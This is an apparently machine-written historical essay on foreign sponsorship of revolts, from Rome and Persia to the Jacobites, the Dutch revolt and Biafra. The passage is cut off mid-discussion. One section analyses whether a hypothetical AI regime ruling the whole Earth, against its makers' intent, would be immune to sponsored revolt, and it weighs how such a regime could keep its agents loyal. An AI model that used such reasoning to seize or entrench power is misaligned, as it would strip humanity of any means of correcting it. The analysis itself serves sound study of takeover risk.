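# Foreign sponsors of revolt, and whether an AI regime without outside rivals would be harder to break up

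## What does an outside sponsor give a revolt, and why does it matter for a world ruled by AI?

Foreign sponsorship of revolt is the help that a government gives to people fighting another government from inside that government's territory. Rulers practised it in antiquity and governments still do, often because it costs less than open war. If an AI system ever took control of the whole Earth, its opponents would have no foreign government to turn to, and some writers on AI infer that such a regime could last far longer than any state has.

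The Jacobite rising of 1745 is a short example of foreign sponsorship. James II of England lost his throne in the revolution of 1688, and his heirs, the Stuarts, spent the following decades in exile trying to get it back. By 1745 his son, also named James, was the pretender, meaning he claimed a throne that someone else, George II, held. Britain had entered a major European war in 1739, and the historian Daniel Szechi writes for The National Archives that the war revived French and Spanish interest in a Jacobite revolution. France planned an invasion of England for 1744 under James's son, Charles Edward Stuart, but bad weather, the Royal Navy and the hesitation of France's English allies prevented it.

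Charles went ahead without the French army. On Szechi's account, he hid his plan from both the French and British governments. Irish merchants in Nantes helped him fit out two ships with money, arms and Irish soldiers in French service. A British warship damaged one so badly that it turned back, and the other landed him in the Hebrides in July 1745. Many Scottish Jacobites at first refused to rise without major French support. Charles won most of them over by promising that the French would invade, and the English Jacobites rise, once he had raised Scotland and marched south, so the expectation of a foreign army was enough to bring men into the revolt.

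After Charles took Edinburgh, the French government committed itself to him in the *Treaty of Fontainebleau, October 24, 1745*. The ministers of Louis XV dealt with him as Regent of the Kingdom of Scotland, promised him a corps from the Irish and other regiments to fight under his orders, and agreed to negotiate a trade treaty once peace returned. In a secret article, Charles agreed to let those regiments recruit in the lands he controlled. The treaty made France a sponsor in the full sense, meaning an outside power that gives a revolt money, arms, troops, shelter or recognition. The Earl Marischal, who was pleading the Jacobite case at the French court, reported in a letter of 30 November (now in The National Archives) that he had asked for 6,000 foot soldiers and 500 dragoons. He wrote that the ministers seemed to agree but "made great difficulty as to the passage". The French force that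 gathered at Dunkirk never sailed. Charles's army got as far as Derby, retreated, and lost to the Duke of Cumberland at Culloden in April 1746.

The rising had a second aim, which conflicted with the first. According to the University of Aberdeen's *Securing Union*, the rebels captured Edinburgh and then issued a proclamation promising to revisit the Union of 1707, which had joined Scotland to England. The historian Allan Macinnes makes a stronger claim, that the proclamations of 1715 and 1745 promised to revoke the Union and summon the Scottish Estates, the old parliament, and that Charles never summoned it. Scotland in 1745 was halfway to being a breakaway province, a region that tries to leave a state and rule itself. Many of Charles's soldiers joined him because they opposed the Union, but he wanted to rule England and Ireland too.

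### Four things a foreign rival can provide

A foreign rival can most obviously give a revolt money, arms and troops, together called "supplies" here. It can also provide sanctuary, recognition and a visible alternative. Perkin Warbeck's career illustrates the first two. From 1491 he claimed to be a son of Edward IV, and so the rightful king of England in place of Henry VII. According to Kleineke (2024), in *Unrest in the West*, he moved from the French court to that of Margaret of Burgundy in Flanders and then attached himself to the Archduke Maximilian. In July 1495 he tried to land in Kent, where local forces slaughtered his vanguard of about 300 men while he watched from his ship. He sailed to Ireland, but Henry's deputy drove him out. In November he rode into Stirling, where James IV of Scotland took him in.

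Sanctuary is territory outside a regime's reach where rebels can rest, train and recruit. It let Warbeck continue after a defeat. Henry VII could hang the followers he caught but could not reach the pretender himself, who lost men and time with each failure but remained a threat.

Recognition is the formal acceptance by other states that a rebel government or new state is legitimate. Several European courts treated Warbeck as the prince he claimed to be, and James IV married him to the daughter of the earl of Huntly. Charles Edward Stuart got more explicit recognition in a treaty with articles on alliance and future commerce, like those governments sign with each other. Although recognition supplies no soldiers, it makes hesitant subjects more willing to join the rebels by giving them reason to think the rebels may one day be the government.

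A visible alternative is a foreign society whose example makes subjects or officials doubt their own regime. The rival's prosperity or form of government is enough, provided that people across the border can learn of it. The rival need not do anything, or even know that it has this effect.

Modern researchers count some of this and leave the rest out. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish project that records the world's armed conflicts, has a dataset on outside help to warring parties between 1975 and 2017. Meier (2022), in *UCDP External Support Dataset (ESD) Codebook*, defines external support as militarily relevant assistance that an outside party provides to a main warring party with the intent to help it in that conflict. She sorts it into ten types:

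- troops
- access to infrastructure, or joint operations
- weapons
- materiel and logistics
- training and expertise
- funding
- intelligence
- access to territory
- other support
- support of unknown type

Most items on the list are supplies, and access to territory amounts to sanctuary. The definition excludes diplomatic support and help that a state gives unintentionally, for example because it cannot police its borders, so any count based on it misses recognition and the visible alternative. *Trends in Outside Support for Insurgent Movements* (Byman, Chalk and colleagues, 2001), a RAND study of the years after the Cold War, covers more kinds of help. It lists safe havens, money, political backing and direct military assistance as the most useful, and finds that states were no longer the only important providers, because diasporas had sustained several strong insurgencies. But a diaspora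 can raise money for rebels only if the government of the country where it lives allows it.

All four differ from invasion because a sponsor works through the regime's own people, while an invading army sets out to beat the regime's forces itself and can do so without help from the regime's subjects. Meier draws a similar line when she excludes from the list of outside supporters any state that is itself a main party to the conflict. In practice the two are often mixed. James IV crossed the English border on Warbeck's behalf in September 1496, pulled down some towers over two days, and went home. The invasion itself did very little, but Henry VII paid for his response with a forced loan of £40,000 and a parliamentary tax of some £120,000, and the tax set off a revolt in Cornwall whose leaders had received no help from Scotland. They wrote to Warbeck, inviting him to lead them, but the king's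 army crushed them at Blackheath, near London, before he arrived. Warbeck landed in Cornwall anyway in September 1497, gathered a force that contemporaries put at 8,000, failed to hold Exeter and fled. Henry hanged him two years later. James's largest effect on England came through the tax Henry raised in response, and nobody in Edinburgh seems to have planned it.

### Kautilya, Machiavelli and Hobbes

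*Kautilya's Arthashastra*, a Sanskrit manual for kings that tradition dates to around 300 BC and many modern scholars date later, explains how a foreign ruler who tempts an official to turn on his master can gain whether or not the plot succeeds. If the official succeeds and defects, the foreigner has destroyed an enemy and gained his land. If the master finds out and kills the official, the dead man's relatives and everyone with a similar guilty secret become afraid, and their fear unsettles the kingdom. A sponsor may therefore back a revolt that it expects to fail, and its backing can be half-hearted. Kautilya advises the king's spies to warn a wavering frontier chief, "This enemy makes a cat's-paw of you", and to tell him that the enemy will sell him back to his own lord when he is of no more use.

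Two chapters later, *Kautilya Arthashastra* (Shamasastry's 1956 translation) divides the dangers to a king into four classes, according to whether they begin inside or outside and whether their abettors are inside or outside. A sponsored revolt begins inside and has abettors outside. Kautilya advises the king to win over local abettors with honours, gifts and lower taxes, and to set foreign ones against the conspirators by planting false warnings, or have them murdered. Two details complicate using Kautilya as an authority on foreign sponsors. He ranks the plot that begins inside and has its abettors inside as the gravest of the four. And in the earlier chapter, "external" trouble means disaffection among district chiefs, boundary officers, forest tribes and conquered kings, people at the edge of the realm who might combine with an enemy. Shamasastry's "foreigners" may include some of them.

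In chapter 4 of *The Prince*, written around 1513, Niccolò Machiavelli asks why the Persian empire did not rebel against Alexander the Great's successors. He answers by contrasting two kinds of kingdom. The Ottoman sultan governed through servants whom he appointed and moved as he liked, while the king of France ruled among barons who had hereditary lands and subjects who loved them. A foreigner could get into France by winning over a baron, because "one always finds malcontents and such as desire a change". This would not work against the Ottomans, because the sultan's ministers were hard to corrupt and a corrupted minister brought no followers with him. Once conquered, however, the Ottoman kind of state would be easy to keep, whereas in France the surviving barons would lead repeated revolts.

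On this view, a state is open to an outside sponsor when it contains people who command loyalty of their own. This depends on how the regime is built, and it would still be true if there were no foreigners. But Machiavelli's own example shows that a state without such people isn't necessarily safe. Alexander's successors faced no risings except those they provoked themselves, and they provoked many by fighting one another for his empire.

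In chapter 29 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes, who was trying to explain a civil war, lists the diseases that weaken or dissolve states. The first is a ruler accepting less power than he needs to keep the peace. When he later tries to take the missing power back, it looks like an injustice and his subjects resist. Foreign states, which "let slip few occasions" to weaken a neighbour (Standard Ebooks edition), support the resistance. Hobbes's examples are English. The Pope supported Thomas Becket, the Archbishop of Canterbury, against Henry II, and the French supported the barons in their rebellion against King John. In both cases the quarrel came from old concessions by earlier kings, and foreign support then made it worse.

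Hobbes also gives an early account of how a visible alternative abroad can encourage revolt. The smaller Greek cities suffered constant sedition, he writes, because one faction wanted to imitate Sparta and another Athens, and many Englishmen welcomed the civil war because they saw how rich the Dutch had become and thought a change of government would make them rich too. He also blames the histories of Greece and Rome, which led young men to think it lawful to kill a king if they first called him a tyrant. Hobbes thought no monarch should let such books circulate without a corrective. If he is right, people can be unsettled by the example of a society that no longer exists as well as by a living neighbour, and no frontier can keep that example out.

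### A regime with no outside

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency could prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and could control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory. The term is deliberately broad and could cover a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

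Bostrom saw advantages in a singleton, such as an end to arms races, but also one large danger, that it might turn out bad. When a state goes wrong today, he argued, other states limit the damage. They may overtake, invade or intervene in it; some of its people may emigrate; better technology may filter in; and more flourishing societies may serve as a model for reform or revolution. None of these protections would operate in a bad singleton. Emigration corresponds closely to sanctuary, and the foreign model to the visible alternative. Intervention can include supplies.

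The case at issue here is narrower. An AI regime, as the term is used below, means rule over the whole Earth by one AI system, or by a group of AI systems acting together, with goals that its makers did not intend. No such regime exists. Nor should one assume that it would be a singleton, because Bostrom's definition already includes the power to defeat internal threats, and a singleton is therefore safe from revolt by definition. Whether an AI regime would have that power is the thing to find out. The argument that it would at least be safer than any earlier state runs as follows:

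1. Many revolts succeed only because a sponsor helps them.
2. A sponsor must stand outside the regime's control, since a regime can disarm or punish anyone within its reach who helps rebels.
3. A regime that covers the whole Earth has no outside.
4. Such a regime is therefore free of this cause of break-up.

Step 1 depends mostly on the word "only". Warbeck had several sponsors and Charles Edward Stuart had a signed treaty, but both lost, so their cases show that sponsorship happens but tell us little about whether it decides the result. For that we need evidence from states that did break up with foreign help, counts comparing rebels with and without sponsors, and regimes that faced no strong rival. If empires without rivals fell apart at about the usual rate, sponsors matter less than the argument requires.

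Machiavelli's barons give a reason to doubt the claim in step 2. A baron with his own land and soldiers can shelter and arm rebels while nominally remaining a subject. An AI regime might have similar figures, perhaps a regional administrator or one of several cooperating AI systems, so the claim depends on how reliably the regime could keep its agents loyal. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI would make this loyalty far easier to secure than it has ever been.

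Even if no outside power exists when the regime takes over the whole Earth (step 3), one could appear later. It could be one of Bostrom's space colonies, for example, or a breakaway province that held out long enough to help others. How likely this is depends on how quickly a new power could grow before the regime noticed and acted.

The conclusion covers only one cause of break-up, and removing foreign rivals might make some of the others worse. Kautilya recommended that a king with a disaffected minister or general either correct his own fault or try "pointing out the danger arising from an external enemy". A ruler of the whole Earth would have no external enemy to point to, which leaves only the first option.

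## How did Rome and Persia use each other's rebels and pretenders?

Rome and Persia faced each other for about seven hundred years, from a meeting between the Roman general Sulla and a Parthian envoy in the 90s BCE to the peace of 628 CE. Until 224 the Persian side was the Parthian empire, ruled by the Arsacid family. The Sasanian dynasty then overthrew the Arsacids and ruled until the Arab conquest. The two empires invaded each other many times, but neither could hold the other's heartland for long. A Roman in trouble with his emperor, or a Persian noble in trouble with his king, therefore always had another great court to go to. If foreign sponsors often decide revolts, we should see it in the history of these two empires.

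Most of the evidence comes from the Roman side, because hardly any Parthian texts survive (Kaizer, *Parthians & Sasanians*). For the first century CE the main source is Tacitus, a Roman senator who wrote two or three generations after most of the events. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Tacitus*, he relied on stock ideas about barbarians but also used Roman archives, and his account of the factions among the Parthian nobles is reliable. Some of his detail probably came from envoys who had travelled to Rome to ask for a new king, and so from one side of the quarrel, and he is more reliable on who fought whom than on their reasons.

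### Labienus and the hostage princes

The Persian side had the first success. Brutus and Cassius, Julius Caesar's assassins, sent an officer named Quintus Labienus to ask the Parthian court for help against Caesar's heirs. Their defeat at Philippi in 42 BCE left Labienus with no side to return to, and he stayed with King Orodes II. Cassius Dio writes in *Roman History, 48.25* that Labienus persuaded Orodes to go to war, and that he received a large force along with the king's son Pacorus. The defenders of Apamea in Syria drove them back from the walls, but the Roman garrisons in the countryside joined Labienus without a fight. These soldiers had served under Brutus and Cassius and knew him well. Mark Antony, who then ruled the Roman East, had posted them to Syria because they knew the country.

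Labienus then led his Roman troops into Asia Minor while Pacorus stayed in Syria with the Parthians. According to William Smith's Victorian *A Dictionary of Greek and Roman biography and mythology*, hosted online by Perseids, Labienus caught and killed Antony's governor Saxa in Cilicia, and almost every city on his way submitted. He took Alabanda and Mylasa by force, but Stratonicea held out. He put the title "Parthian imperator" on his coins, which must have looked strange to Romans, since a general normally took such a title from a people he had beaten. In 39 BCE Antony's general Ventidius defeated Labienus, who died while fleeing. Pacorus was killed in battle against Ventidius the next year.

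Labienus won more territory with Persian help than any other Roman rebel, and much of it came from Roman soldiers changing sides. The Parthian army made it safe for them to do so. His success ended once Antony and Octavian had settled their quarrel and Antony could spare troops for the East.

In 20 BCE, Kaizer writes, King Phraates IV of Parthia accepted Rome's choice of king in Armenia and returned the legionary standards that Rome had lost in an earlier defeat, and Rome promised not to interfere in Parthia. Phraates also sent several of his sons to live under Augustus as hostages. Tacitus thought he did so less from fear of Rome than from distrust of his own people, who could not rally round a prince living in Italy. The arrangement protected Phraates but gave Rome several pretenders with good claims to the Parthian throne.

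Some Parthian nobles later asked Augustus for one of these princes, and in 8 or 9 CE Rome helped to install Vonones. According to Tacitus, his subjects complained that he cared little for horses and hunting, and the Jewish historian Josephus wrote that they could not bear to obey a man who had been a slave to foreigners. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Artabanus (Arsacid kings)*, nobles who thought the West had made him soft brought in another Arsacid, Artabanus II, who lost his first campaign against Vonones and won the next. Coins of both men from the mint at Seleucia on the Tigris carry the same two dates, 10/11 and 11/12, so the struggle probably lasted some time.

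Vonones fled to Armenia and took its vacant throne. Artabanus objected. The emperor Tiberius did not want a war over Vonones, but the Romans would not hand him over either. They kept him in Syria with a mock court, according to Livius' *Vonones I*. When Tiberius's nephew Germanicus came east in 18 CE, Artabanus asked him to remove Vonones from the border. Rome gave up its pretender as part of a peace treaty, and Germanicus moved him to Cilicia, where his guards killed him the next year as he tried to escape.

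In 35 the Parthian nobles again asked Rome for a king. Artabanus had grown powerful, had put his son on the Armenian throne, and had written to Tiberius about the lands the old Persian kings once held. Tiberius sent another of Phraates's sons, who died on the way, and then a grandson named Tiridates. He also appointed an able governor of Syria, Lucius Vitellius, to support Tiridates, and installed a rival king in Armenia, neither of which Augustus had done for Vonones. The new Armenian king's Iberian, Albanian and Sarmatian allies beat the army Artabanus sent. With a Roman army on the Euphrates and some of his own nobles in revolt, Artabanus withdrew to Hyrcania, near the Caspian Sea. Tiridates had himself crowned at Ctesiphon, the capital.

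Vitellius had already taken the legions back to Syria because he "thought it enough to have displayed the arms of Rome", as Tacitus writes in *The Annals*. Before long another group of nobles turned against Tiridates and recalled Artabanus, who drove him out without much trouble. Encyclopaedia Iranica attributes this partly to the lack of Roman support. Rome still gained from the affair. In the spring of 37 Vitellius and Artabanus met on the bank of the Euphrates and made terms. Artabanus promised to stay out of Armenia and gave a son as a hostage, and Rome recognised Parthia's independence within its existing borders.

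The last of these princes was Meherdates. In the late 40s some Parthians who hated the cruelty of King Gotarzes II secretly petitioned the emperor Claudius to free Meherdates. The governor of Syria, a lawyer named Cassius, escorted him to the river crossing at Zeugma and warned him that the enthusiasm of barbarians soon cools, according to a passage of Tacitus reproduced by Classical Wisdom. Meherdates then went by way of Edessa, crossed the Tigris and lost to Gotarzes in 49, according to Livius' *Gotarzes II*. Smith adds that Gotarzes spared his life but cut off his ears.

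In each of these cases, nobles who had already fallen out with their king asked Rome for help. Rome provided a prince, an escort and its recognition, but no Roman army fought inside Parthia for any of the three princes. The nobles wanted a weak king of the right family, and some of them changed their minds once they had one. Each prince had Rome's support because he had lived there, but his years in Rome were also his enemies' best argument against him.

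### Armenia and the kings in between

Much of this struggle took place in Armenia and in a string of small kingdoms along the Euphrates. Their rulers had their own soldiers, treasuries and courts, but each owed obedience to one of the empires. Hartmann argues in *Herrscher mit geteilten Loyalitäten* (rulers with divided loyalties) that such kings did not regard the imperial borders as binding. They kept up friendly relations with the other empire so that they could react if their overlord got into trouble. Unlike a rebellious governor, who had to beat his emperor, a border king could change overlords.

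Parthia was more exposed to foreign-backed revolt than Rome. Rome ruled mostly through provinces and had client kings mainly at its edges. The Parthian king governed much of his empire through vassal kings, eighteen of them by the Roman writer Pliny's count, including some close to the capital. According to Hartmann, he also seems to have had no large standing army, so he depended on the troops that vassals and governors brought. When Trajan marched into Mesopotamia in 114, King Abgar of Edessa, a Parthian vassal, rode out to meet him with gifts of horses, armour and 60,000 arrows.

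It is hard to know what such a ruler was doing, as the case of an earlier Abgar of Edessa shows. In 53 BCE the Roman general Crassus lost his army and his life at Carrhae. Plutarch and Cassius Dio both blame Abgar, who had come to terms with Rome about ten years before. In Plutarch he leads the Romans into a waterless desert, and in Dio he attacks them from behind during the battle. Hartmann doubts both stories, because Crassus took the usual trade route and the Romans fought in a square, so Abgar could hardly have got behind them. Abgar probably joined Crassus when the Roman army looked overwhelming and left when he saw its weaknesses. The Parthian king evidently did not think him a traitor, since Abgar's son later inherited the principality. Perseids has a similar story about Meherdates's defeat, involving treachery by a king of Edessa, and it deserves some of the same doubt.

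An accusation of dealing with Parthia could also be useful to the emperor. In 72 CE the governor of Syria reported that Antiochus IV of Commagene, a client king on the Euphrates who had sent troops to help Rome in several wars, had made a treaty with the Parthians. The emperor Vespasian let the governor invade, then annexed the kingdom. Antiochus retired comfortably, and his son Epiphanes fled to the Parthian king, who received him with honour and later wrote to Rome on his behalf. Josephus says nobody ever found out whether the charge was true. Many modern historians think the charge was a pretext for taking a good river crossing, while Hartmann finds real negotiations plausible.

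Armenia was the largest of the border kingdoms and the only one that both emperors openly claimed. Its nobles were split into pro-Roman and pro-Parthian parties, and whichever party lost could appeal to its patron for help. Cartwright describes one such contest in *The Roman-Parthian War 58-63 CE*. In 52 the Parthian king Vologases I invaded to put his brother, another Tiridates, on the Armenian throne. Members of the pro-Roman party went to Rome for help, and Nero sent his best general, Corbulo. By 60 Corbulo controlled the country and Rome had installed its own king. Two years later the Parthians forced a Roman army to surrender. The settlement that followed let Parthia name the king of Armenia and Rome crown him, and in 66 Tiridates travelled to Rome to take his crown from Nero.

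A sponsor could gain something in Armenia without replacing the ruler in Rome or Ctesiphon, so it was easier to compete there than in either capital. Roman writers usually made the competition look more one-sided than it was. Tacitus, for example, credits Germanicus with giving Armenia a king in 18 CE, but according to Encyclopaedia Iranica the Parthian king had already appointed the same man.

### The false Neros

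Nero killed himself in 68, and over the next twenty years impostors claimed to be him. He had been popular in the Greek-speaking East, few people had seen his body, and he was rumoured to be hiding among the Parthians. Dyrlaga's *Nero rediviws?* counts at least three impostors. The one who appeared in 68 had no known link with Parthia, but both later ones did.

Terentius Maximus, from the province of Asia, posed as Nero in the reign of Titus (79–81). He looked and sounded like Nero and sang to the lyre as Nero had. He gathered a few followers in Asia and more on the way to the Euphrates, then went to the Parthian ruler Artabanus III. Cassius Dio writes that Artabanus, who was angry with Titus, received him and began preparing to return him to Rome. John of Antioch, writing centuries later, says Terentius told the Parthians that they owed him a favour for Armenia. He got little from them,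 they found out who he was, and he soon died.

The other appeared in about 88, under Domitian. Suetonius, who was a young man at the time, writes that the Parthians supported the pretender eagerly and were reluctant to give him up. Tacitus writes that they nearly went to war over him.

Dyrlaga doubts that the Parthians could have sent an army to Rome to support a false Nero. After Vologases I died in the late 70s, several Arsacids fought over the empire. A united Parthia could perhaps raise fifty or sixty thousand horsemen, but Dyrlaga estimates that none of the rivals could have raised more than forty thousand. A ruler who sent his cavalry to Rome would have lost his throne to a cousin. Even a victory would have brought him little, because a false Nero who gave land to Parthia would soon have lost the Romans' support. Dyrlaga concludes that the Parthians helped the impostors as political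 blackmail, to worry Rome and impress rivals at home. The numbers are guesses from ancient figures, and no source gives the Parthians' motives, but the argument fits their decision to hand back the last impostor.

The Parthians offered real troops at least once. In 69 their king Vologases offered 40,000 mounted archers to Vespasian, who was fighting for the Roman throne, but Vespasian's side had already won by the time the envoys arrived. Vologases seems to have been stronger than any of his successors for a generation, and he chose the claimant who was likely to win anyway.

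### The Sasanian period

The Sasanian kings were more aggressive than the Parthians, and in the 250s Shapur I overran much of Syria and took Antioch. Several ancient writers connect the city's capture with a citizen named Mariades. John Malalas, a sixth-century chronicler from Antioch, says the city council had expelled Mariades for embezzling money meant for the chariot races, and that he then offered to betray the city to Shapur. An anonymous Greek historian adds that the wealthier citizens fled while the common people stayed, because they liked Mariades and wanted a change. Shapur plundered the city and withdrew, and he had Mariades killed once he no longer needed a guide. Malalas says Mariades was beheaded, and the soldier and historian Ammianus Marcellinus says he was burned alive.

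Persian nobles imprisoned Hormizd, a son of King Hormizd II, when his father died in 309. He escaped, reached the Roman court in about 324 and lived there for some forty years. When the emperor Julian invaded Persia in 363, Hormizd was one of his cavalry commanders, and a letter by Julian's friend Libanius suggests that Julian hoped to make him king. Ammianus, who took part in the campaign, describes how Hormizd persuaded the garrison of one island fortress to surrender. At the next large town the defenders called him a traitor and a deserter. Hormizd marched with a larger army than any earlier pretender sponsored by Rome, but he had little support inside Persia, and no Persian noble is known to have risen for him. Julian died of a wound in June, and his successor gave up Nisibis and other border lands to get the army home.

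In 484 the general Illus, who had fallen out with the emperor Zeno, had an officer named Leontius crowned emperor at Tarsus. They sought allies in Italy and elsewhere, including the Armenian nobility and the Persian king Peroz. Peroz died that same year in a disastrous war against the Hephthalites, a people of Central Asia, and no Persian army came. Zeno's troops soon defeated the rebels and besieged them in a mountain fortress. When it fell in 488, Zeno had both men beheaded. He also took away the hereditary rights of most of the local princes in Roman Armenia because, as the historian Procopius explains, they had sided with Illus.

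By the sixth century both courts were trying to control the use of each other's rebels and pretenders by treaty. In 562 Justinian and Khosrow I agreed to a fifty-year peace, and the historian Menander the Guardsman preserved its terms. People who had defected during the war could return home if they wished. In peacetime neither empire would receive fugitives from the other, and each would send them back, even against their will. Governments do not usually promise in writing to return fugitives unless fugitives have caused trouble. The clause is the best evidence that both empires saw the danger, because it comes from a negotiated text and not from a court historian explaining a defeat.

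The promise lasted about ten years. In 572 nobles in the Persian part of Armenia killed the Persian governor and asked the emperor Justin II for help. He took them under his protection and refused to give them up. He had other reasons for wanting a war, including the yearly payment the treaty required of him, but the revolt gave him an opportunity. The war lasted almost twenty years and ended because of another revolt.

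In 590 a Persian general named Bahram Chobin marched on the capital. Courtiers had already deposed and killed King Hormizd IV, and his young son Khosrow II fled to the Roman frontier and asked the emperor Maurice for help. Bahram also wrote to Maurice, offering him the fortress city of Nisibis if he stayed out. Maurice gave Khosrow money and a large army. The army joined Armenian troops and supporters whom Khosrow's uncles had raised in Persia, and together they beat Bahram in 591. In return, Khosrow gave Rome the fortress of Dara, the town of Martyropolis and a large part of Persian Armenia. He kept the peace for as long as Maurice lived.

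An army mutiny under an officer named Phocas ended that in 602. Phocas had Maurice and his sons killed, but a rumour spread that the eldest, Theodosius, had escaped. Narses, the general who had helped to restore Khosrow, rebelled at Edessa and appealed to him for help. Khosrow announced that he would avenge Maurice and produced a young man said to be Theodosius. In the Armenian history attributed to Sebeos, this man persuades the leading citizens of Theodosiopolis, a fortress in Roman Armenia, to open the gates. The Byzantine historian Theophylact insists that the real Theodosius was dead. That account suited Phocas's successor, Heraclius, since a living son of Maurice would have had a better claim to the throne.

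Over the next fifteen years or so, Persian armies took Syria, Palestine and Egypt, and Khosrow kept them for himself. The young man disappears from the record early on. Heraclius counterattacked in the 620s, the Persian nobles overthrew Khosrow in 628, and the next king returned the provinces. Heraclius then supported a Persian general, Shahrbaraz, who seized the throne in 630 and held it for about forty days before his own side killed him.

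### Why most of them failed

Khosrow II was the only pretender who clearly succeeded. He differed from the others in several ways, and it is hard to say which mattered most. He had been a reigning king, he had spent about a year abroad rather than half a lifetime, his rival was not from the royal family, and the Roman army stayed with him until he had won. Tiridates had the nobles' support but not the army's, and he lost the throne as soon as enough nobles went back to Artabanus. Hormizd had only the army's support. Labienus had some of both, and he did well until Rome could send a proper force against him.

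The sponsors' aims also explain much of why they abandoned some claimants and kept backing others. They usually wanted Armenia, a quiet frontier or a distracted neighbour, and they could often get these from the king they were threatening. Vonones, Tiridates and the last false Nero each lost their sponsor when the two governments came to terms. Maurice could expect more from a grateful Khosrow than from Bahram, and he kept supporting Khosrow.

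Both empires survived all of these revolts, and none permanently split either one. Labienus held much of Asia Minor for a year or so, and border districts changed hands in 591. Ardashir, the rebel who destroyed the Parthian dynasty in 224, was a minor vassal from southern Iran. Nothing suggests that he had Roman help, although Kaizer thinks that Rome's invasions in the previous century had weakened the Parthians. Encyclopaedia Iranica notes that Greek and Latin authors hardly mention his rise, because the Romans were not then concerned with Iranian affairs. Earlier, in the 120s BCE, the ruler of Characene, at the head of the Persian Gulf, had broken away and taken Babylon while the Parthians were fighting nomads in the east. He had no known sponsor, and a stronger Parthian king soon reconquered the region.

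A deposed king could sometimes regain his throne with help from a vassal inside the empire instead of a foreign sponsor. When the Parthian nobles drove out Artabanus II again near the end of his reign, he took refuge with his vassal Izates of Adiabene, who reconciled the two sides and restored him to the throne. Artabanus rewarded Izates with the right to wear an upright tiara and sleep on a golden couch.

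Sponsoring rebels and pretenders did the most damage when it led to war. The war that Khosrow began in Maurice's name exhausted Rome and Persia, and within a few years of the peace Arab armies took Syria and Egypt from Rome and began the conquest of Persia. The supposed Theodosius accounts for little of this, since Khosrow would probably have found another reason to attack a usurper with a disloyal army. Other cases of sponsorship may never have reached the historians, because a plot that a king discovered early, or a border lord who quietly got better terms by threatening to change sides, would leave little trace.

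| Case | Sponsor | Kind of help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labienus, 40–39 BCE | Parthia | Army, sanctuary | Took much of Asia Minor; defeated and dead within two years |
| Vonones, from 8/9 CE | Rome | Recognition, later sanctuary | Reigned briefly; lost to Artabanus II |
| Tiridates, 35–36 | Rome | Recognition, show of force, diversion in Armenia | Crowned, then expelled |
| Meherdates, 49 | Rome | Recognition, escort to the border | Defeated and mutilated |
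| False Neros, c. 80 and c. 88 | Parthia | Sanctuary, threats of war | One died; the Parthians gave the other up |
| Mariades, 250s | Persia | Invading army | Antioch sacked; Shapur killed him |
| Hormizd, 363 | Rome | Sanctuary, invading army | Julian died and the army withdrew |
| Illus and Leontius, 484–488 | Persia (asked) | None arrived | Besieged and beheaded |
| Khosrow II, 590–591 | Rome | Sanctuary, money, army | Regained his throne; ceded territory |
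| Supposed Theodosius, after 602 | Persia | Recognition, army | Helped to win one fortress; Persia kept the conquests until 628 |
| Shahrbaraz, 630 | Rome | Agreement with Heraclius | Took the throne for about forty days |

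## When has foreign backing broken up a state?

Neither Rome nor Persia ever split permanently because of a revolt the other sponsored. Several later states did lose provinces to foreign-backed rebels, and in some of these cases there is enough evidence to make a reasonable guess at how the rebels would have done alone.

By 1585 the Dutch had been in revolt against their hereditary ruler, Philip II of Spain, for almost twenty years, and they were losing. An assassin had killed their leader, William of Orange, in 1584, and Philip's general, the Duke of Parma, was besieging Antwerp, their largest city. In the Treaty of Nonsuch of August 1585, Elizabeth I of England agreed to help them openly. She promised some 5,000 infantry and 1,000 cavalry, and took two Dutch ports as security for her costs. Antwerp surrendered before her soldiers could relieve it.

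Her army did little better afterwards. Its commander, the Earl of Leicester, quarrelled with the Dutch and went home, and two English officers handed the town of Deventer and a fort near Zutphen to the Spanish. English help mattered more for its effect on Philip, who decided to invade England and spent a fortune on the Armada of 1588. Two years later he sent Parma's army into France to stop a Protestant from taking the French throne, and the Dutch used its absence to recapture town after town in the north and east. Spain accepted the independence of the seven northern provinces in 1648 and kept most of the south. English money and men may well have saved the revolt in the mid-1580s, when it had no other ally. The French civil war, which nobody had started to help the Dutch, probably did as much for it.

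France helped the American colonies in secret before it did so openly. From 1776 it sent gunpowder, muskets and cannon through a front company that the playwright Beaumarchais had set up. After the Americans captured a British army at Saratoga in October 1777, France signed treaties of commerce and alliance with them on 6 February 1778. The treaty of alliance named American independence as its direct purpose and barred either party from making peace without the other. In the autumn of 1781 a French fleet kept the Royal Navy out of Chesapeake Bay while George Washington, with an army that was nearly half French, forced Lord Cornwallis to surrender at Yorktown. Without that fleet the British could have reinforced Cornwallis by sea or evacuated his army. Britain might still have given up eventually, since it was trying to hold a large and often hostile population across an ocean, but it gave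 up when it did because of a defeat that the Americans could not have inflicted alone.

France did badly out of helping the Americans win. The American envoys agreed preliminary terms with Britain in November 1782 without consulting the French, despite their treaty with France. The war cost France more than a billion livres, and the debt helped bring on the crisis in which Louis XVI lost his throne.

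### Bangladesh and Biafra

Biafra and Bangladesh seceded within four years of each other, both from young states with borders inherited from British rule, and both after massacres of their people. Only Bangladesh had a neighbour with a large army that was willing to invade on its behalf.

Biafra was the Eastern Region of Nigeria, the homeland of the Igbo. In 1966 mobs and soldiers killed thousands of Igbo in northern Nigeria, and more than a million people fled to the east. The region's military governor, Odumegwu Ojukwu, declared independence on 30 May 1967, and the federal army attacked in July. In August the Biafrans crossed the Niger and got more than halfway to Lagos, then the federal capital. But by May 1968 federal troops had taken Port Harcourt, Biafra's last major port, and a blockade was starving the people inside a shrinking enclave. Estimates of the dead, most of them civilians,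 run from half a million to three million. Biafra surrendered in January 1970.

Five members of the United Nations recognised Biafra: Tanzania, Gabon, Ivory Coast, Zambia and Haiti. France never did, but it sent weapons through Gabon and Ivory Coast, and Portugal let the Biafrans use its island colony of São Tomé as an air base. Cargo planes landed at night on a widened stretch of road at Uli. The Nigerian government had much better suppliers, from both sides of the Cold War. Britain, which had large oil interests in the country, sold it rifles, ammunition and armoured cars. The Soviet Union, which wanted influence in West Africa, sold it fighters and bombers.

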